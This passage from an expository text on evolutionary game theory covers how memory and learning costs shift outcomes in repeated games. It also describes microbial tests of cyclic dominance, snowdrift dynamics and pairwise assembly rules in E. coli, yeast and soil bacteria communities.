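Suppose first that a memory-one player's costs are 0.01 higher than a reactive player's, a difference of 1 per cent of the benefit of cooperation. At β = 100, this lowers every entry for memory-one mutants in the table above by 0.01 and raises every entry for reactive mutants by the same amount. Memory-one players still take over when the cost of cooperation is 0.1. At 0.2, the share they need to spread rises from 6 to about 19 per cent, and at 0.3 from 36 to 55 per cent. At 0.4, reactive players now replace them. From this last replacement alone, a biologist could not tell whether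 memory was costly or the cost of cooperation was slightly higher than it seemed.

In the snowdrift game, a learner with sensitivity 16 can invade a population with sensitivity 2, but its payoff advantage is only 0.011. If its greater sensitivity lowers its payoff by more than that, which is about 1.5 per cent of its payoff among its own kind, the learner with sensitivity 2 replaces it and the two no longer coexist. If the reduction is instead 0.01 per unit of sensitivity, sensitivity stops rising at 4.27 rather than 5.58. Above about 0.021 per unit, sensitivity would not rise from 0 at all.

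A cost on sensitivity changes the donation game more. Without one, sensitivity rises endlessly. The gain from extra sensitivity shrinks exponentially as sensitivity rises, so any cost proportional to sensitivity eventually outweighs it. Sensitivity stops rising at about 4.6 if the cost is 0.01 per unit, and at about 6.9 if it is 0.001. In this model, explaining noisy learning requires a cost in most prisoner's dilemmas but not in a snowdrift game, so comparing learners from the two kinds of game would be more informative than studying either alone.

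In the stag hunt, a small cost proportional to sensitivity would only lower the value at which the population branches, as a linear cost did in the continuous snowdrift game.

### Evidence that longer memory helps

Other models give the opposite result for memory. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, let strategies and memory length evolve together. Their players contribute to a common pot, and each player responds to how often it and the others contributed in the rounds it remembers. Each population had ten players, who started with a memory of one round. In two-player games, memory grew, cooperators replaced defectors, and the average payoff rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection stayed more common than cooperation.

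Longer memory won because it made players better at invading, not because it made them harder to invade. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if selection favours no mutant against it, and this holds for mutants of any memory length. But robust strategies still drift to similar ones that are not robust, as TFT drifts to ALLC. Players with longer memories are then better at invading, on average, because they can punish more precisely. This advantage was large enough that an intermediate memory length evolved even when memory substantially reduced players' payoffs.

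The order of events is more likely than the payoffs to explain why Schmid and colleagues found the opposite. Stewart and Plotkin's mutant arrives with a complete strategy and competes against residents whose strategies stay the same until it has succeeded or failed. In the two-level method, both players keep searching, and a larger memory means a larger space to search. The payoffs alone do not explain the difference. In the two-player simulations, a contribution costs a player 0.4 after its own share of the return and gives its partner 0.6, a cost-to-benefit ratio of two thirds. At that ratio, Schmid and colleagues found that reactive players replace memory-one players when β = 100. They also found that memory-one players beat players who remember two rounds when β = 10.

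When strategies and memory evolved together in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, memory became longer than it would by drift alone if the benefit of cooperation and the population size were high, and shorter if they were low. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that longer memory supports cooperation mainly in long games, since short games leave little to remember.

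Several studies compare whole populations in which everyone has the same memory. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, found that memory-one populations usually cooperate more than reactive ones. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reports that when players could remember two rounds, populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1 per cent reached the highest possible payoff in prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games, stag hunts and games where cooperating is always better. When players could remember only one round, populations got stuck in many snowdrift games where the players would do best to take turns.

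These results concern the payoff a type earns against its own kind, and Schmid and colleagues agree that more memory usually increases that payoff. The results do not show that a type with more memory could spread when rare. Nowak's simulations do support the importance of extreme strategies, however. He drew two thirds of the mutants' probabilities from values close to 0 or 1. When he drew them evenly instead, populations reached the highest payoff in only a few games.

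## Laboratory tests with microbes

Most of the results so far come from equations and simulations, but researchers can make the same comparisons in living populations of microbes, because a flask holds billions of cells and bacteria can pass through ten generations in a day. A researcher mixes two strains, lets them grow, moves a small sample to fresh food, and repeats this for several days. Starting each strain in turn at 5 per cent of the mixture shows whether it can invade the other. After testing every pair, the researcher can grow all the strains together and check whether the pairwise results predicted the outcome.

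### Toxin, resistance and growth in *E. coli*

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make colicin, a toxin that kills related bacteria. Producers carry genes for the toxin, for a protein that protects them from it, and for another protein that bursts the cell to release the toxin. Only a small fraction of the cells burst, but the strain as a whole grows slowly. Sensitive bacteria lack these genes and grow fast, but the toxin kills them. A few become resistant through mutation, usually one that changes a surface protein the toxin attaches to. The cell also needs that protein for tasks such as taking up nutrients, so resistance slows growth too.

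Benjamin Kerr and co-authors measured these costs in 2002. They grew two strains together for a day and compared how many times each had doubled:

| Doublings | in liquid | on plates |
|---|---|---|
| resistant strain, per doubling of the sensitive strain | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| resistant strain, per doubling of the toxin producer | 1.91 | 1.90 |

If we can simply combine the two ratios, the sensitive strain doubles roughly three times as often as the producer when no toxin is present.

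The toxin kills no cells when the resistant strain competes with either of the others, so growth rates decide both contests. The resistant strain displaces the producer, and the sensitive strain displaces the resistant one. The producer displaces the sensitive strain by killing it, which completes a cycle like rock–paper–scissors. If resistance did not slow growth, the sensitive strain would have no advantage over the resistant one and the cycle would break.

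Kerr and co-authors then grew all three strains together in three environments, with three replicates of each. In the first, they grew the bacteria on still plates and transferred each day's growth by pressing the old plate and then a fresh one onto the same velvet, so the patches of bacteria kept their positions. In the second, the cells mixed freely in shaken flasks. The third also used plates, but they pressed the old plate onto the velvet four times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

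After a week, or about 66 generations, all three strains were still abundant on the still plates. Photographs showed resistant patches advancing on producers and producers advancing on sensitive patches. In the flasks, the sensitive strain and the producer fell below detectable levels, and the resistant strain took over. The scrambled plates gave nearly the same result, so the flasks differed from the still plates because of mixing rather than because the food was liquid.

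Their computer simulation shows why. It has a grid of 62,500 sites, each empty or occupied by one cell. When the program picks a cell, the cell dies with probability 1/4 if it is sensitive with no producers nearby, 5/16 if it is resistant and 1/3 if it is a producer. If producers occupy a share f of a sensitive cell's neighbourhood, its probability of dying rises by ¾f. A sensitive cell is therefore more likely to die than a producer when f exceeds 1/9.

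If the neighbourhood is the whole grid, as in a flask, producers face an invasion barrier. They gain on sensitive cells only if they make up more than about one cell in six. Rare producers and rare resistant cells both die out among sensitive cells, so neither can invade a sensitive population. But the mixed simulation started with producers well above the barrier, so they wiped out the sensitive cells. The resistant cells then displaced the producers, and no sensitive cells were left to displace the resistant cells.

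If the neighbourhood is only the eight adjacent sites, a single producer fills an eighth of it. That is more than a ninth, so even a lone producer can outlast the sensitive cells beside it. The review *Spatial structure* gives a similar explanation for real bacteria. In a mixed culture, rare producers bear the burden of making a toxin whose benefits they share with the other cells, whereas on a surface they kill their neighbours and take over the cleared space.

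The researchers stopped after a week because by then the sensitive strain had produced many new resistant cells, which their model did not allow for. In the simulation, coexistence also broke down when the cost of resistance was too small or too large. The costs depend on the growth medium, though they can be the same against every opponent. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (2023) reports that the strains ranked the same by growth rate in three media, but the gap between producers and sensitive bacteria was smaller in the media where the strains grew faster.

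Killing alone can also produce a cycle. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains of E. coli* (2020) describes three engineered strains, each of which makes a different toxin and is immune to the toxin of the strain it is meant to beat. The weakest strain did best. A weak killer leaves more of its victims alive, and they kill its enemy. In rock–paper–scissors, if Rock's win over Scissors is a fifth as large as the other wins and every loss equals the opponent's gain, the three balance at 45 per cent Rock, 45 per cent Scissors and 9 per cent Paper.

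Cycles seem to be uncommon among bacteria that make toxins. Wright and Vetsigian (2016), in *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria*, tested whether antibiotic-producing strains could invade one another when rare, and found no cycles. Several strains could not invade one another, so whichever was most abundant often kept the rest out. Antibiotics helped a strain resist invaders when it was common but made it a worse invader when it was rare, which is consistent with the barrier in Kerr's simulation.

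### Yeast that feed their neighbours

Yeast, the earlier example of a snowdrift game in nature, feeds on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits it into glucose and fructose. The reaction happens near the cell wall, and the cell that made the enzyme captures only about 1 per cent of these sugars. The rest drifts away to other cells. Jeff Gore and co-authors (2009) created cheats that do not make invertase and grew them with producers. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (2013) recounts that the two strains usually settled at a stable mixture. Each can invade the other when rare, as in the snowdrift game.

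The 1 per cent of glucose that a producer keeps is enough to explain this if extra glucose helps a hungry cell more than a well-fed one. Suppose, for example, that growth equals the square root of the glucose a cell gets, and that making invertase reduces growth by 0.02. A lone producer among cheats gets 0.01 units of glucose and grows at 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08, while the cheats do not grow. A lone cheat among producers gets 0.99 units and grows at 0.995, while the producers get 1 unit and grow at 0.98. Each type can therefore invade the other, and the mixture settles at about 6 per cent producers. If growth were simply proportional to glucose, a producer would gain 0.01 and lose 0.02 in every mixture, and cheats would replace the producers.

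*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025) uses the experiment to warn that labels can mislead. Calling invertase production "cooperation" led researchers to expect that cheats would displace the producers, as defectors do in a prisoner's dilemma. But on sucrose alone, a producer grows better than a cheat even without help from others, so the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model. The warning seems fair, and it applies to any game that researchers choose before measuring the payoffs.

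### From pairs to whole communities

Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017), in *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, used eight species of soil bacteria to test whether the outcomes of pairwise competition could predict which species survive in larger groups. They proposed the rule that species that all coexist in pairs survive together, and any species that a survivor excludes dies out. If A and B coexist and A excludes C, the rule predicts that A and B survive and C dies out.

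Each competition ran for five cycles of 48 hours, with a 1,500-fold dilution into fresh food after each cycle. The rule predicted survival in groups of three species with about 90 per cent accuracy. For groups of seven or eight species, Friedman and colleagues also needed the results from the trios to reach similar accuracy.

The rule's 90 per cent accuracy is clearly better than the roughly 72 per cent achieved by predicting that every species always survives, but the improvement is smaller than the headline figure suggests. The 72 per cent baseline comes from the supplementary material, which lists the survivors of 53 trios that had a single, repeatable outcome. Growth rates predicted even the pair outcomes poorly. When one species grew much faster than the other, coexistence was about as likely as the loss of the slower species. A Lotka–Volterra model fitted to the pair data predicted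 no better than the rule.

Later experiments supported the rule for small groups. *Interspecies bacterial competition regulates community assembly in the C. elegans intestine* (2021) reports that pair outcomes predicted 20 three-species communities in the gut of a worm, while the growth of each species alone did not. In *Community composition of microbial microcosms follows simple assembly rules at evolutionary timescales* (2021), Meroz, Tovi and colleagues followed 87 communities of two or three species for about 400 generations. Most communities changed as the bacteria evolved, but the changes in trios matched those in pairs.

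Pairwise tests must use the same conditions as the community they are meant to predict. In *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* (2019), heavier dilution, which acts like a higher death rate, shifted the advantage from slow-growing species to fast-growing ones. At intermediate dilutions, pairs that one species had dominated either coexisted or became bistable, and groups of three and four species shifted in the same way.

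### Communities whose members exclude each other

In *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, Chang, Bajić and colleagues (2023) started instead with 12 communities that were already stable in the laboratory. They isolated the members and ran hundreds of competitions between pairs from the same community under the same conditions. The most common outcome was that one species excluded the other. By Friedman's rule, many of these species should not have coexisted.

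Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026), in *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, report that as many as 60 to 70 per cent of the species pairs in such experiments fail to coexist alone. The exclusions formed a clear ranking, in which a species that beat another also beat those below it. At most 0.3 per cent of the trios formed a rock–paper–scissors cycle, compared with about 25 per cent expected from random interactions, so such cycles probably do not hold these communities together.

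The choice of communities explains some of the disagreement with Friedman and colleagues. They combined species without knowing which would coexist, while Chang and colleagues studied only species that already did. Species that need a third species to survive are easy to find in stable communities but rare in random trios. Community size probably matters too, since Chang and colleagues' communities had up to ten species, according to CNB-CSIC, the Spanish research centre where one of them works.

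In tests since 2024, predictions from pair results have been less than 90 per cent accurate for small groups. In *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion in a Simple Synthetic Community* (2025), researchers added various bacteria to a culture of *E. coli* and yeast. The pair results were inconsistent with 8 of 36 three-species cultures (22 per cent), each time because the yeast survived unexpectedly. Hogle (2025), in *Violation of the pairwise assembly rule in 3 and 4-member communities*, tested four species, in original and antibiotic-resistant forms, at four concentrations of the antibiotic streptomycin. At least one pair that could not coexist alone survived together in 291 of 922 samples with three species and in 116 of 512 samples with four.

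Hogle's figures are not directly comparable with Friedman's 90 per cent, because a single failing pair counts against a whole sample in Hogle's test, while Friedman's figure measures survival species by species. Hogle's test also overlooks species that died out when the rule predicted they would survive. Pair results are therefore a useful but unreliable way to predict outcomes among three or four species, and their reliability depends on the species and the conditions.

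Data on trios improve predictions for larger communities. *Decoding emergent properties of microbial community functions through subcommunity observations* (2025) studied communities that break down the pollutant aniline. A machine-learning model trained on pairs predicted how well communities of five to nine species broke down aniline, but the correlation between predicted and measured values was only 0.49. Training the model on trios raised the correlation to 0.78, and adding larger groups made little further difference.

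### Why pair results mislead

A third species can rescue a loser without changing how any two species affect each other. Suppose that three types have these payoffs:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Type 3 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |

When only two types are present, Type 1 replaces Type 3, and the other two pairs coexist. Friedman's rule predicts that Type 3 dies out, but all three coexist, at 40, 40 and 20 per cent, because Type 3 earns such a high payoff against Type 2. The three types do not form a cycle, and each payoff still depends on only two types.

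Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi showed that such indirect effects can produce communities like Chang's. They simulated Lotka–Volterra models with 80 species and random interactions. When competition was strong and varied, most stable communities contained at least one pair that could not coexist alone, and in a community of ten species, up to 60 per cent of the pairs could be of this kind. Cycles became rarer in models where some species were generally stronger competitors than others, as in the experiments. The simulations do not establish that indirect effects caused the pattern in Chang's cultures.

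In principle, knowing the size of every interaction would be enough to predict which species coexist, but small measurement errors lead to larger errors in the predictions. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi estimated that, with measurement errors of about 10 per cent, only about half of the sets of species predicted to coexist would do so in communities that amplify errors moderately, and only 15 per cent in communities that amplify them four times as much.

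A third strain can also change how two others interact. For example, one strain might start growing after one hour at a rate of 0.9 per hour, and another after two hours at a rate of 1 per hour. The late starter overtakes the early one after 11 hours, so it wins if the food lasts longer than that. If a third strain makes the food run out after 8 hours, the early starter beats the late one instead. Manhart and Shakhnovich (2018), in *Growth tradeoffs produce complex microbial communities on a single limiting resource*, modelled this kind of competition and found that a strain can beat every rival one at a time and still go extinct when all of them grow together.

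In other communities, the third species supplies food. Many bacteria live partly on what others excrete (cross-feeding). *Cross-feeding enables robust coexistence between four bacterial species* (2026) attributes the coexistence of a community tested in 31 simple nutrient conditions to cross-feeding. A competition between only two of its species would leave out whatever the other two provide.

When a pair of species is bistable, the winner depends on the starting frequencies. Only one trio in Friedman's experiment consistently had different survivors depending on its starting mixture, but the starting mixture matters more in some other communities. *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability* (Lopes, Amor and Gore, 2024) reports four stable states, each dominated by a different species, in a community of six species from the human respiratory tract. Bistability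 was also widespread among the pairs. The pair results were therefore a good guide to the community, provided that the researchers tested each pair with each species starting in the majority. Starting every pair at equal shares would have hidden the alternative outcomes.

### Species are not strategies

Kerr's producers and sensitive bacteria were genetically the same apart from the toxin genes and a marker for counting them, and Gore's cheats differed from producers in not making invertase. Experiments like these come close to comparing two strategies. Two species of soil bacteria, by contrast, differ in thousands of genes, and differences in diet, waste products and growth rate all affect their competition. The outcome shows which species wins but not which trait was responsible, so it cannot confirm a payoff matrix proposed for one behaviour.

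Population sizes also change during these experiments, and when species grow at different rates, this can affect which ones survive, as in the earlier Lotka–Volterra example. Experiments that record only "coexists" or "excludes" leave out the sizes of the invasion fitnesses.

These competitions were also too short to detect the small differences that decide many repeated games. Five cycles of 1,500-fold dilution amount to about 53 generations. A strain that starts at half the population and falls behind by 1 per cent per generation would still make up 37 per cent of it at the end, and could easily be mistaken for a coexisting strain or a neutral mutant. Microbial experiments have therefore tested mutual invasibility, invasion barriers and large costs quite directly, but those described here could not have detected an indirect invasion or a complexity cost of the size that makes TFT lose to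 ALLC.
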